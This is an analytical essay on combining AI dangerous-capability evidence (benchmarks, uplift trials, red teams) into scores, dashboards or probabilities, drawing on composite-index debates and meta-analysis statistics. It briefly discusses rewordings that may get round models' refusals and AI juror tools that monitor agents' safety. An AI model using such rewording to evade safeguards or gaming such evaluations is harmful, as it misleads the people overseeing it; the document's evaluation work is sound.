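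The arithmetic mean gives the two models the same score because it lets A's low trial result fully offset its high benchmark result. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, illustrates the problem with two countries measured on four indicators. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although their situations are very different. The handbook also points out that the weights in such an average determine how much of one indicator offsets a given amount of another. If a benchmark and a trial have equal weights, a fall of 0.1 on one cancels out a rise of 0.1 on the other.

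Compensation can stop an average from ever triggering action. If model A answered every benchmark question correctly, its normalised benchmark score would be 1.25, but with the other two results unchanged, its mean would be only 0.65. A mean of 1.0 would require a benchmark score of 2.30, which means answering 184% of the questions correctly.

The geometric mean, which multiplies the three results and takes the cube root, lets a high result offset low ones less. It brings the handbook's uneven country down to 2.14 and leaves the other at 6. This makes sense if high scores are good and one success shouldn't make up for a serious failing. With risk indicators, high scores are bad, so the geometric mean makes the uneven model look safer. If the trial had found no uplift, model A's score would have been zero, however well it had done on the benchmark.

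One remedy is to take the geometric mean of the safety margins, the distances between each result and 1.0. Model A's margins are 0.05, 0.85 and 0.45, and their geometric mean is 0.27. Subtracting this from 1.0 gives A a risk score of 0.73, while B's stays at 0.55. This reverses the order of the models even though the type of average is the same, so a developer that announces only that it will use a geometric mean could still produce either ranking.

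With the maximum, low results cannot offset a high one. Model A scores 0.95, which shows the developer that one source of evidence is close to the threshold. But even a large and careful trial that found no uplift would leave A at 0.95. Once a benchmark has saturated, the maximum would also put every new model over the threshold, causing false alarms.

Some rules give a score between the mean and the maximum. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) assessed 11 language models for social harms such as bias, rather than for dangerous capabilities. Three AI models judged each answer, and the researchers combined the judges' scores using log-sum-exp, a formula that gives extra weight to high scores. A setting in the formula controls how close the result comes to the maximum. At the setting used in *SHARP*, model A would score 0.76.

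Averages can hide rare but severe failures, but that is not enough reason to rule out single scores. Abhishek and colleagues object to averages on these grounds, yet their main measure is still a single number, the average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same average risk over all 901 prompts (0.46 and 0.45), but scored 3.50 and 3.78 on the worst 5%. The gap is modest, and the researchers caution that the data cannot separate some closely ranked models. Still, a company could set a limit on this measure and reject any model that exceeded it.

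The right rule for combining results depends on how they are related. If two teams run the same trial and their results differ only by chance, a weighted average is better than either result alone. If the results concern alternative routes to the same harm, the highest matters most, because an attacker can choose the easiest route. If they concern successive steps on one route, the lowest may matter most, because an attacker must complete even the hardest step.

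None of these descriptions fits a benchmark and a trial that have opposite results on the same question. Model A is almost at the threshold on the benchmark but far below it in the trial. Its mean of 0.55 describes a moderately capable model, which neither result supports. Model B gets the same score, but its three tests do support that description.

### A probability as the single number

A better single number would be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. It has a clear meaning, and probability theory supplies a rule for combining evidence. The calculation starts with a prior, the probability before anyone looks at the results. It then uses a likelihood ratio for each result, which is how many times more probable that result would be if the model had crossed the threshold than if it had not. A ratio above 1 counts as evidence of danger, and a ratio below 1 as reassurance.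 The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × benchmark ratio × trial ratio

Suppose the prior probability that a model has crossed the threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The model then does well on a benchmark, and a result that good is six times as probable for a model that has crossed the threshold as for one that hasn't. On its own, this raises the probability to 40%. A trial then finds no significant uplift, which is one-sixth as probable for a model that has crossed the threshold. The two ratios cancel out, and the probability returns to 10%.

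That answer depends on taking both results at face value. The table shows what happens if one of them deserves less weight.

| Assumption | Benchmark ratio | Trial ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results at face value | 6 | 1/6 | 10% |
| Trial deserves less weight | 6 | 1/2 | 25% |
| Trial deserves no weight | 6 | 1 | 40% |
| Benchmark deserves less weight | 2 | 1/6 | 3.6% |
| Benchmark deserves no weight | 1 | 1/6 | 1.8% |

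The final 10% is much less stable than the initial 10%. The probability could rise as high as 40% if it turns out that the trial's participants never learned to use the model properly, or fall to about 2% if the benchmark turns out to have little connection with laboratory work. Someone who sees only the 10% can't tell that it depends on two strong results that point in opposite directions.

Part of this uncertainty can be calculated, because the likelihood ratio for a trial that finds no significant effect depends mainly on the trial's statistical power. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a trial needs about an 84% chance of detecting an effect at the threshold to give a ratio of 1/6. A trial with a 53% chance would give a ratio of only 1/2.

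The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a doubling were the threshold, the trial's result would therefore have a ratio of about 2/3, which, combined with the invented prior and benchmark ratio, would leave the probability at 31%. If the threshold were a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the probability would be 16%. This simplified calculation ignores the size of the measured effect, which was slightly negative and therefore somewhat more reassuring. The same trial can thus provide weak or fairly strong evidence, depending on how large an effect the developer is worried about.

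Likelihood ratios for benchmarks are harder to justify, because few models have been through both a benchmark and a large trial. The ratio for a high score also shrinks toward 1 as a benchmark saturates, because nearly every new model then gets a high score, whether or not it is dangerous.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the results are independent, given whether the model has crossed the threshold. Two benchmarks with a ratio of 6 each would raise a 10% prior to 80%. But if the second benchmark only reworded the first, it would add no evidence, and the correct probability would be 40%. The same problem arises if a red team judges the quality of a model's written answers and a benchmark has already tested much the same thing.

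A defender of single scores could reply that these are faults of a crude calculation. A full probability model would treat the likelihood ratios as uncertain and allow for overlap between the results. Suppose that, after examining both studies, the developer considers three cases equally likely: both results deserve full weight, the trial's ratio should be 1/2, or the benchmark's ratio should be 2. Averaging the resulting probabilities of 10%, 25% and 3.6% gives an overall probability of 12.9%, which already takes account of the doubts about each source.

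The reply is right about the immediate decision. If the developer has to choose now and has promised stronger safeguards whenever the probability exceeds 15%, it needs only the 12.9% figure, whether that comes from three similar estimates or from three that are far apart.

The spread does matter if the developer can wait. Suppose a month spent reading the trial's transcripts would show which of the three cases is correct. There is a one-in-three chance that the probability would turn out to be 25%, and the developer would then have to add stronger safeguards. If all three estimates had been close to 12.9%, the month's work could not have changed the decision. A report that gives only the average omits the information in the full model that distinguishes these situations.

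The people who supply the inputs may also disagree as widely as the forecasters did about the risk of an outbreak. A developer that chooses its own prior has a lot of influence over the final probability. For example, when the evidence from the benchmark and the trial cancels out, the final probability equals the prior, whether that was 10% or 30%.

Publishing the prior and the ratios would at least make the disagreement specific. A critic who thinks the trial had little better than an even chance of detecting a dangerous effect can replace 1/6 with 1/2 and get 25%. The developer then has to defend its estimate of the trial's power, which statisticians can check.

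## The case for a dashboard

Critics can challenge a developer's estimate of a trial's power only if they can see the trial's result on its own. In the example of models A and B, the arithmetic mean gave both a score of 0.55. Someone who saw A's three results side by side (0.95 on the benchmark, 0.15 in the uplift trial and 0.55 from the red team) would want to know why the first two were so far apart. Beginners may have been unable to use the model's knowledge, or the trial may have been too short. Either explanation would be more useful to a regulator than the mean, but someone who saw only the mean would have no reason to look for one.

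One can also object in principle to adding such results together, because the formula must set how much a model's answers count relative to people's achievements. In the example, equal weights make four percentage points on the benchmark count as much as one percentage point of uplift in the trial. No experiment established that ratio, and a developer that uses a dashboard can report both results without inventing one.

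### The dispute over national welfare

Economists have had this argument for decades about gross domestic product (GDP), which measures a country's output but is often used to measure how well its people are doing. In 2009, a commission set up by the French president to look for better measures, and led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, argued that present well-being and sustainability should be measured separately. It compared them to a car's speed and remaining fuel. A driver needs to know both, so a gauge that merged them into one number would be no use. A country can improve life now by using up resources it will need later, and a single total could rise while it does so.

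The comparison fits an AI dashboard with separate panels for biology and cybersecurity. But when a benchmark and a trial give conflicting results about the same risk, the dashboard is more like a car with two speedometers, one reading 30 and the other 90. The driver should see both readings, because the average of 60 could be badly wrong, but still has to decide whether to brake.

The chairs of a follow-up group, whose recommendations the OECD published, concluded that no single metric would ever measure a country's health well, and that policy needs a dashboard. In a more detailed critique of single numbers, *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011), the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion defined a mashup index as one whose producer can choose the ingredients and weights freely, limited only by the available data. GDP is different because market prices supply its weights and economic theory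 helps people interpret it. By this definition, a score that averaged a benchmark, a trial and a red-team rating would be a mashup index.

Ravallion's main example was the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. Any formula that combines income with life expectancy implies a price for an extra year of life. Ravallion calculated that in the 2010 edition this price ranged from about 50 cents in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The UN had just adopted a multiplicative formula, partly so that a high score on one component would compensate less for a low score on another. As a result, Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of over 150 years to catch up with the next-lowest country.

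Members of the index's team objected that it was never a complete measure of welfare, so its trade-offs did not express anyone's values. Ravallion replied that the formula contains trade-offs whatever its designers intended, and that users may act on ones they would reject if they saw them. He suspected that the designers had never checked the trade-offs.

He also showed that the rankings were fragile. When he recalculated the index with a different formula, New Zealand fell from 3rd place to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd, even though the new scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the old ones. A developer that reports a high correlation between two versions of a risk score could likewise be concealing a large change for the one model that matters.

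A single ranking can also encourage governments to improve whatever is easiest. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that his president had ordered him to raise the country's position in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking. The minister did so with a few simple legislative changes, which he admitted were unlikely to help the country's development.

Ravallion accepted that averaging can reduce measurement error and that the Human Development Index had drawn attention to health and schooling. He wanted index producers to disclose their trade-offs, test how stable their rankings were and let users change the weights online. Even then, he doubted that people could learn much more from the indices than from monitoring the components separately.

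Defenders of composite measures reply that a dashboard leaves the hardest step to the reader. In *On dashboards and indicators*, Marc Fleurbaey (2026) argues that anyone who makes consistent decisions from a dashboard is ranking its dimensions, whether or not they write the ranking down. He does not want the summary number reported alone either, because when it falls, everybody wants to know which component caused the fall. He thinks the two should always go together, and that the summary should come first, with the panels chosen to explain it. An AI evaluator following this approach would start with a question, such as how likely a beginner is to succeed in making a pathogen, and then choose indicators that bear on the answer, rather than collect every available biology test and work out afterwards how they fit together.

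Separate indicators can also hide how problems combine. Suppose that in each of two villages, half the households lack clean water and half lack schooling. In one village the same households lack both, while in the other every household lacks exactly one. A dashboard of the two rates would look identical for both villages. The Multidimensional Poverty Index tries to capture this difference by counting a household as poor if it is deprived on at least 30% of ten weighted indicators. Ravallion criticised the weights, which in effect equate a child's death with a combination of missing household goods. Alkire, Foster and Santos (2011) replied in *Where Did Identification Go?*, whose title refers to the step of deciding who counts as poor. Separate national rates don't contain enough information for that step.

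The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models has the same problem. If success on each core task were unrelated to success on the others, the separate success rates would imply that about 2% of the group with models completed all three, compared with about 1.2% of the internet-only group. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, because the successes in both groups were concentrated in the same few people. A reader who multiplied the separate rates would have put the wrong group ahead, though only nine people completed all three tasks. A dashboard can show the combined result in its own panel if the same people attempted every task, but it can't do this for a benchmark and a trial, which have no participants in common.

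The dispute has ended in something close to a compromise. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. The group, which included Stiglitz, acknowledges that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard cannot show whether a country is better off overall. It therefore also recommends a few headline measures. Its members could not agree on any, but they still published the dashboard. Being able to publish without such agreement is a practical advantage for AI evaluators, who are no closer to agreeing on weights and have less time to wait.

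### The Systemic Risk Index

A working AI dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, appeared in September 2026. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes the index, which the group EuroSafeAI hosts for journalists, policy analysts and other readers without technical training. It covers 18 models and uses 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The researchers sorted the benchmarks into four risk categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

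Many of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, including all those that count towards the weapons and cyber offence grades. Others test, for example, whether a model corrects a misattributed quotation, or how differently it rates democratic and autocratic leaders. The researchers first give the model each item as published, but leave that result out of the grade because the model may have seen the item in training. They then reword the item, change its tone, frame it differently and ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they place the item in an invented workplace, with documents and a conversation history. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, and the dashboard converts them into letter grades from F- to A+.

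Readers can switch between two ways of combining the results. The average setting uses all the altered versions. The worst-case setting takes the lowest score on each item and then averages those low scores. Every model does worse under the worst-case setting, by 14 to 37 points. Four of the 18 illustrate the range:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.9 | 73.1 | 14.8 |
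| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44.8 | 16.2 | 28.6 |

Gemma and the small Llama model look equally safe if we compare only their average scores. But their scores differ by more than 14 points in the worst-case setting, which means Llama's behaviour depends much more on how someone asks.

Some of the fall would occur even if the wording made no difference. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of refusing a harmful request each time, however it is phrased. Its average score would be 90, but it would refuse all five altered versions of a request only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 59. That score is still useful because someone with bad intentions can ask five times, but a large fall does not prove that a particular phrasing gets round the model's safeguards. To show that, the researchers would have to repeat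 the same wording five times and compare the results. Some rewording may also have changed the request itself. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did.

A slider controls how much a model's general capability counts against it. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

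Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general intelligence index run by the company Artificial Analysis, and w is the weight the reader chooses, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a capable model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 50, and a weaker model has a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20.

| Capability weight | Capable model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
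| 0 | 85 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 69 |
| 1 | 50 | 80 |

The weaker model overtakes the other at a weight of about 0.43. The slider makes the choice of weight visible, as Ravallion wanted, but the dashboard contains no evidence about which weight to choose. The formula also uses general capability, so a model with unusual skill in virology and ordinary skill elsewhere would lose no extra points.

The dashboard is most useful when readers expand a category's grade to see the benchmarks behind it, each with a short description and a link to the original source. In the worst-case setting, Google's models get a B- for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, with a score of 60.9. That is the mean of 97.2 on HarmBench, which consists of direct requests for chemical or biological harm, and 24.6 on SOSBench, which asks for help specific enough to be of practical use. The B- describes neither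 result, but a reader who expands the row sees an A+ next to a D- and has good reason to ask how the requests differ.

The same row includes WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. Its scoring is reversed, so an F means that a model knows a lot. Every company's models get an F, including Anthropic's, whose category grade is an A-. Emmerson and colleagues label WMDP a "diagnostic" and leave it out of the grade because they do not think it reflects the risk they want to measure. Both grades can be right, since a model can have dangerous knowledge and usually refuse to share it. But a reader who wants to know what the model could do if its safeguards failed would learn more from the F, and must open the row to find it.

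The Index therefore combines a dashboard with a set of single scores, and the scores have the usual weighting problems. The overall grade works out as the unweighted mean of the four category scores. The loss-of-control category uses only one benchmark, a set of forced-choice questions on topics such as whether the model wants power, so that benchmark determines a quarter of the overall grade. Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is uneven and that experts could reasonably disagree about which benchmarks belong in which category. They published their code and data so that others can make different choices.

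A larger limitation here is that the Index contains only benchmarks. It can show that HarmBench and SOSBench results conflict, but it cannot include a finding that beginners with a model did no better in the laboratory than beginners without one. A model that scored badly on every biology benchmark would get a bad grade even if a large trial found that it produced no uplift.

### A dashboard for models A and B

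To show such a conflict, a dashboard would need more than a list of results. The table sketches such a dashboard for models A and B. All the details are invented, and the results and thresholds are the same as before. Each trial had 100 people with the model and 100 without, and the brackets give 95% intervals.

| | Benchmark | Uplift trial | Expert red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Quality of the model's own answers | Change in beginners' success rate | Specialists' opinion of how much the model would help |
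| Threshold | 80% correct | 20-point rise | 8 out of 10 |
| Model A | 76% | 3-point rise (−6 to +12) | 4.4 |
| Distance to threshold | 4 points | 17 points | 3.6 |
| Model B | 44% | 11-point rise (+1 to +21) | 4.4 |
| Distance to threshold | 36 points | 9 points | 3.6 |
| Date of test | September | February | August |
| Version tested | Release version | Earlier version, filters off | Release version, filters on |
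| Known weaknesses | Nearly saturated; no human user | Participants had little practice with AI | Four specialists; no comparison with a search engine |

The dashboard shows a different concern for each model, and a mean of 0.55 hides both. Model A's benchmark result is close to the threshold, although its trial comfortably rules out a 20-point rise for the people and the version tested. Model B's benchmark result is far from the threshold, but the interval for its trial extends just past 20 points, so the trial has not ruled out a dangerous effect.

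The dates and versions suggest a possible explanation. The trial of model A took place seven months before the benchmark test and used an earlier version, so both results could be correct if the model improved in between. The evaluators could check this easily by running the benchmark on the February version. If that version also scored about 76%, they could discard this explanation and look more closely at how the participants used the model.

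The record of filters matters for a similar reason. The specialists worked with the filters on, so their low rating may reflect the model's refusals. The rating should not count, alongside the trial, as further evidence that the model lacks the capability.

Stating the type of source prevents another kind of double counting. If the developer added four more benchmarks made of similar questions, model A might have five panels near the threshold and one far below it. A reader could easily count these as five separate pieces of evidence against one. Grouping the benchmarks under one heading would show that they all measure the quality of the model's answers and that there is still only one trial.

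The dashboard shows how far each result is from its threshold in the test's own units, because 4 points on a benchmark and 4 points of uplift are not equally dangerous. This makes the panels harder to compare at a glance. Colours would make comparison easier, but a developer that marks every result below 95% of its threshold green is using a common scale again, with all the assumptions behind it.

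### No verdict, and gaps that look like good news

A dashboard works well as a record of the evidence, but it cannot by itself settle what to do. A board could read the whole table and still disagree about whether to release model A. Its members would weigh the panels in their heads, as Fleurbaey predicts, and outsiders would not learn how. The developer can partly fix this by publishing its decision next to the dashboard, with a reason for trusting one result over another, so that critics can compare the reason with the evidence. But a reason written after the results are in does not replace a commitment made beforehand. If the developer commits in advance to a response when a certain panel crosses its threshold, it has adopted an aggregation rule and has to defend it like any other.

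Missing evidence is a more serious problem, because readers may read it as a sign of safety. If nobody had run a trial of model B, the dashboard would show only the other two results, both at barely half their thresholds. The model would then look safer than it does in the full table, where the trial does not rule out a rise of more than 20 points.

Single scores have this problem too. Without the benchmark, model A's mean would fall from 0.55 to 0.35, and readers could not tell from the new number that a result was missing. A dashboard can show the gap, but only if evaluators fill in a fixed list of panels for every model and write "not tested" and the reason wherever they have no result. Without a fixed list, developers could choose which panels to show. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP similarly marks the aspects of well-being for which it has no adequate indicator.

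Readers can misunderstand even a clearly marked gap. Only 12 of the 21 people who tried the Systemic Risk Index were confident they could tell a missing measurement from a poor result. An empty panel should therefore include a note on what remains unknown. For model B, the note could be that nobody has tested whether beginners succeed more often with the model, and that readers cannot infer this from the benchmark result.

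Some evidence will not fit in a panel. The UN group notes that no metric can meaningfully capture torture or forced disappearances, and recommends that governments monitor them through qualitative reports. Similarly, a virologist might report that model A solved a problem that had held up her work for months. Her account has no threshold or interval, and it would hardly change a rating of 4.4 out of 10. The dashboard would need a space for written accounts like hers.

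## The case for a score reported with its dispersion

A dashboard leaves readers to combine the results themselves, while a single score hides how far apart the results were. An evaluator can address both problems by publishing the score with a measure of dispersion, such as the range or the standard deviation. Models A and B both average 0.55, but A's three results (0.95, 0.15 and 0.55) have a range of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.40, while B's results are identical, so both measures are zero. Readers who notice the second number can tell that A's average comes from conflicting results.

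This format keeps most of the advantages of a single score. A regulator can still compare models, track one model across versions and write a threshold into a rule. The evaluator can publish without first working out which source is right, or even why the sources differ.

The dispersion also helps a developer decide whether to investigate further. In the earlier probability example, reporting the range of 3.6% to 25% next to the average of 12.9% would show outsiders that more investigation could change the developer's decision.

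### Uncertainty within a source and dispersion between sources

The interval around a trial's result shows how much that result might have changed with different participants, and it narrows as researchers recruit more people. Dispersion is the distance between the results of different sources. If a benchmark and a trial differ because they measure different things, recruiting more participants will not bring their results closer.

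A report needs to give both the dispersion between estimates and the interval around each estimate. Model B's three estimates agree, so it has no dispersion, but its trial found an 11-point rise with an interval from 1 to 21 points. On the normalised scale, that interval runs from 0.05 to 1.05, which includes the threshold, so the model could still be dangerous.

Evaluators can also mistake one kind of uncertainty for the other. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, studied AI referees in a wargame, an exercise in which players take roles such as investigator or regulator and a referee decides whether their actions succeed. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refereed the same 378 actions with the same die rolls. When each model could set an action's difficulty freely, they reached different outcomes on 17.5% of the actions.

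Most of that disagreement appears to come from the judges' own inconsistency. When Epstein ran each judge again on the same actions, Gemini changed 13.5% of its own outcomes and Opus changed 15.9%. Two judges with no real difference between them would therefore have disagreed about 14.7% of the time, so the choice of model accounts for only about 3 percentage points. Epstein cautions that nine games are too few to confirm even that gap. Without the repeat runs, each judge's inconsistency would have looked like a difference between the models.

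### How statisticians measure the disagreement

Medical researchers often combine trials of the same treatment, and they have standard statistics for checking whether the results differ by more than chance. The calculation starts with a weighted average in which precise studies count for more. Each study's weight, w, is 1 divided by the square of its standard error. Cochran's Q then adds up the weighted squared distances from that average:

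Q = Σ w × (result − weighted average)²

If k studies all estimate the same effect and differ only by chance, Q should be about k − 1. A much larger value suggests that the true effects differ. I-squared expresses the excess as a share of the total:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

An I² of 75% means that about three quarters of the variation between the results is beyond what chance would explain. Researchers set I² to zero when the formula gives a negative number.

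Because I² is a percentage, it doesn't show how far apart the true effects are. The between-study variance, τ², does. A common estimate is:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

Its square root, τ, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units as the results. Researchers can add τ² to each study's own variance and recalculate the average, which gives a "random-effects" estimate. The simpler "fixed-effect" average assumes every study measures the same true effect.

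The prediction interval is the range that should contain the true effect in a new study of a similar kind:

random-effects average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of the random-effects average, and t is a multiplier that grows as the number of studies shrinks. A developer worried about a new setting needs this interval, which is often much wider than the one around the average. Ten large trials might show precisely that a model doubles people's success on average, but in an eleventh setting it could still have no effect or quadruple it.

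### Pooling the two biology studies

The two 2026 studies of beginners show what these statistics can add. Hong and colleagues estimated that access to models multiplied success by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a hypothetical new laboratory task. Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) on computer tasks. The calculation uses the logarithms of the ratios, so that a doubling and a halving are equally far from no effect. The standard errors of the logarithms, calculated from the intervals, are 0.32 and 0.24.

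| Statistic | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 7.0 | Chance alone would give about 1 |
| I² | 86% | Most of the variation exceeds what chance would explain |
| τ | 0.70 on the log scale | One standard deviation is a factor of about 2 |
| Fixed-effect ratio | 2.8 (1.9 to 4.1) | Assumes one common effect |
| Random-effects ratio | 2.5 (0.9 to 7.1) | Allows the true effects to differ |

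If the two true effects were the same, a Q this large would occur less than 1% of the time. The fixed-effect ratio of 2.8 describes neither study, since it is above the laboratory trial's interval and close to the bottom of the interval for the computer tasks. Someone who saw only "2.8 (1.9 to 4.1)" would think that researchers had measured a moderate effect fairly precisely. Reporting the I² of 86% as well would give them reason not to rely on that estimate.

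The random-effects interval reflects the uncertainty better, but it runs from a slight hindrance to a sevenfold benefit. We can't compute a prediction interval, because the usual formula needs at least three studies. If we assumed that τ were known exactly, the prediction interval would run from about 0.4 to 14.

A more basic objection is that the two studies probably should not be pooled. Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory work, and Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, so an average of the two is not the effect of AI on any task a person could attempt. Anyone who had read the two designs would have expected the results to differ. Q can show that they differ by more than chance, but it can't show whether they conflict or measure different quantities.

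The ratios are also of different types, because the 4.16 is an odds ratio. Assuming 5% success without models, it converts to a ratio of success rates of about 3.6 (2.4 to 5.3). Using these figures lowers Q to 6.0 and I² to 83%, and the pooled ratio stays at 2.8. The difference in scale is therefore easy to correct and matters little here, but correcting it doesn't remove the difference in what the researchers counted.

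The choice of figure from the laboratory trial also matters because Hong and colleagues reported several. Each row of the table combines one of these figures with the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues.

| Laboratory figure | Ratio (95% interval) | Q | Fixed-effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical new task | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Core tasks, estimated from all the evidence | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 8.4 | 2.7 |
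| Core tasks, as observed | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 6.4 | 3.3 |

The observed ratio of 0.79 is the furthest from 4.16, yet it produces the lowest Q because its wide interval makes chance a more plausible explanation for the gap. It also produces the highest pooled ratio, because an imprecise result gets little weight. An evaluator who replaced 1.42 with the less worrying 0.79 would therefore raise the combined estimate of uplift from 2.8 to 3.3.

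I² also depends heavily on the size of the studies. If both teams had found the same ratios with ten times as many participants, Q would be about 70 and I² would be 99%, although the gap between the results would be the same. τ would rise only from 0.70 to 0.75. For a report on dangerous capabilities, τ is therefore the better measure of how far apart the results are, and I² should not appear without it.

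Each study's overall ratio also averages over tasks on which models helped by very different amounts. On one of the coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues set, people with models scored 77.8% and people without them scored 16.7%. On another, both groups scored zero. The interval from 2.63 to 6.87 expresses uncertainty about the average effect, not how much the effect varies between tasks. The laboratory interval for a hypothetical new task does allow for some of this variation, so the two intervals have slightly different meanings.

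### What a standard deviation misses in model A

These methods suit a collection of comparable studies. An evaluator with one benchmark, one trial and one red-team rating is more likely to report a plain standard deviation, such as model A's 0.40, which has its own problems.

One problem is that a standard deviation doesn't show which result is higher. If the results were reversed, with the trial at 0.95 and the benchmark at 0.15, model A would answer only 12% of the benchmark questions correctly but raise beginners' success rate by 19 points, just short of the 20-point threshold. The mean, standard deviation and range would not change. Model A would then be much more alarming, because people would have come close to the threshold in actual work, and the low benchmark score would suggest that the benchmark is missing something.

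Dispersion has no direction, which causes trouble if a developer uses it as a safety margin. Suppose the developer promises stronger safeguards whenever the mean plus one standard deviation reaches 1.0. Model A is just below that, at 0.95. Now suppose the trial had been more reassuring, and beginners with the model had done 3 points worse than those without it. The mean would fall to 0.45, but the standard deviation would rise to 0.56, bringing the total to 1.01 and triggering the safeguards.

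An evaluator can avoid the first problem by naming the source at each end of the range, as in "0.55, from 0.15 in the trial to 0.95 on the benchmark". This is still short enough for a summary, although it already includes some of what a dashboard would show.

Three results also give a very poor estimate of spread. If A's three results were random draws from a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.21 to 2.5. A prediction interval based on three studies would usually be too wide to be useful, because the multiplier t is 12.7, compared with 2.3 for ten studies.

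The three results aren't random draws, either, because the evaluators chose which tests to run. If they added four similar benchmarks that each scored 0.95, A's mean would rise to 0.78 and its standard deviation would fall to 0.31, so the sources would seem to agree more. Grouping similar tests would prevent this, as it would on a dashboard, but somebody has to decide which tests are similar.

### Ratings that only seemed to disagree

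A spread is also misleading if the numbers don't mean the same thing to everyone who supplies them. Epstein ran into this with a panel of four AI judges. Each judge set a difficulty, which is the number a player has to reach on a 20-sided die, and a modifier, which the player adds to the roll. Together these determine the chance of success:

chance of success = (21 − difficulty + modifier) / 20

The four judges gave these ratings for one action:

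| Judge | Difficulty | Modifier | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | +3 | 50% |
| 2 | 11 | +3 | 65% |
| 3 | 17 | +9 | 65% |
| 4 | 12 | +6 | 75% |

The judges' difficulties range over 6 points, which Epstein writes "reads as violent disagreement". But the second and third judges, who differ most on difficulty, gave the action the same chance of success, because the third judge offset a harder target with a larger modifier.

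Epstein first combined the panel's ratings by taking the median difficulty and the median modifier separately, which could produce a pair that no judge had chosen. The corrected method converts each judge's pair into a probability and takes the median probability. The two methods gave different rulings on 307 of the 378 actions, so the error affected the score as well as the spread.

Human specialists could cause the same problem when they rate a model from 1 to 10. One might give an 8 because the model explains a technique well, and another might give a 4 because few beginners could use the explanation, even though both think a beginner would have a 20% chance of success. Evaluators should therefore ask every specialist for the same quantity, such as how many of 100 beginners would succeed with the model, and calculate the spread from those answers.

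Converting the ratings did not make the spread a good warning sign. Epstein predicted that the panel would change the outcome given by the game's rulebook more often when the spread was wide. The panel changed it on 9.1% of actions when the spread was narrow, 10.9% when it was medium and 10.5% when it was wide. The correlation between the spread and a changed outcome was 0.02.

This is a limited test. The exercise had no correct answers to check against, so a ruling that departed from the rulebook was not necessarily wrong. Epstein did not run the panel a second time, so the result doesn't show whether widely spread rulings are less repeatable. The work is also a preprint about a single exercise, and Epstein founded the consultancy that runs it. Still, the finding is a reason to test whether a measure of spread identifies unreliable results before using it that way.

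### Scoring tools that already publish a spread

Some tools for assessing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) already report dispersion. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes one that gives an agent's proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted average across the contexts in which the agent acts and dimensions such as privacy and fairness. The tool also calculates the variance of the individual scores and an optional "concentration coefficient", which is 200 times their standard deviation.

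Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest a different response to each combination of score and variance. If the score is low, they suggest little or no action when the variance is also low and a review of the outliers when it is high. If the score is high, they recommend broad protections when the risk is evenly spread and the strongest protections for the worst areas when it is concentrated.

The sample thresholds don't follow this advice, however. Any action that scores below 30 gets automatic approval, whatever its variance. Suppose an action scores 0.95 on one dimension and 0.05 on three others, all weighted equally. Its overall score is 27.5 and its concentration coefficient is 78. Under the guidance, someone should look at the outlier, but the action would be approved automatically.

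The variance in AURA also means something different from the dispersion of model A's results. An action can endanger privacy without being unfair, so its scores can be widely spread without conflicting. The risk may just be concentrated in one area.

Bousetouane (2026), in *ProofAgent Harness*, comes closer to measuring disagreement about a single question. In this tool, from Bousetouane's company ProofAgent.ai, three AI jurors read the record of an agent's behaviour and score it from 0 to 10 on measures such as safety. The jurors have different instructions: one is strict, one is lenient and one looks for subtle failures. The tool takes the median of their scores and calculates a confidence figure:

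confidence = 1 − (highest score − lowest score) / 10

Scores of 9, 8 and 4 would give a median of 8 and a confidence of 0.5. If the gap between scores exceeds a set threshold, the jurors can read one another's reasoning and score again. The tool also records a dissent when a juror remains well below the median, and it warns when an agent's scores are all high, since the test may have been too easy.

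The name "confidence" overstates what this figure measures, which is only agreement. Three jurors who make the same mistake would get a confidence of 1. The same formula would also give model B's identical results a 1, even though its trial had not ruled out a dangerous effect. When the jurors have scored a second time, some of their agreement may come from having read one another's arguments.

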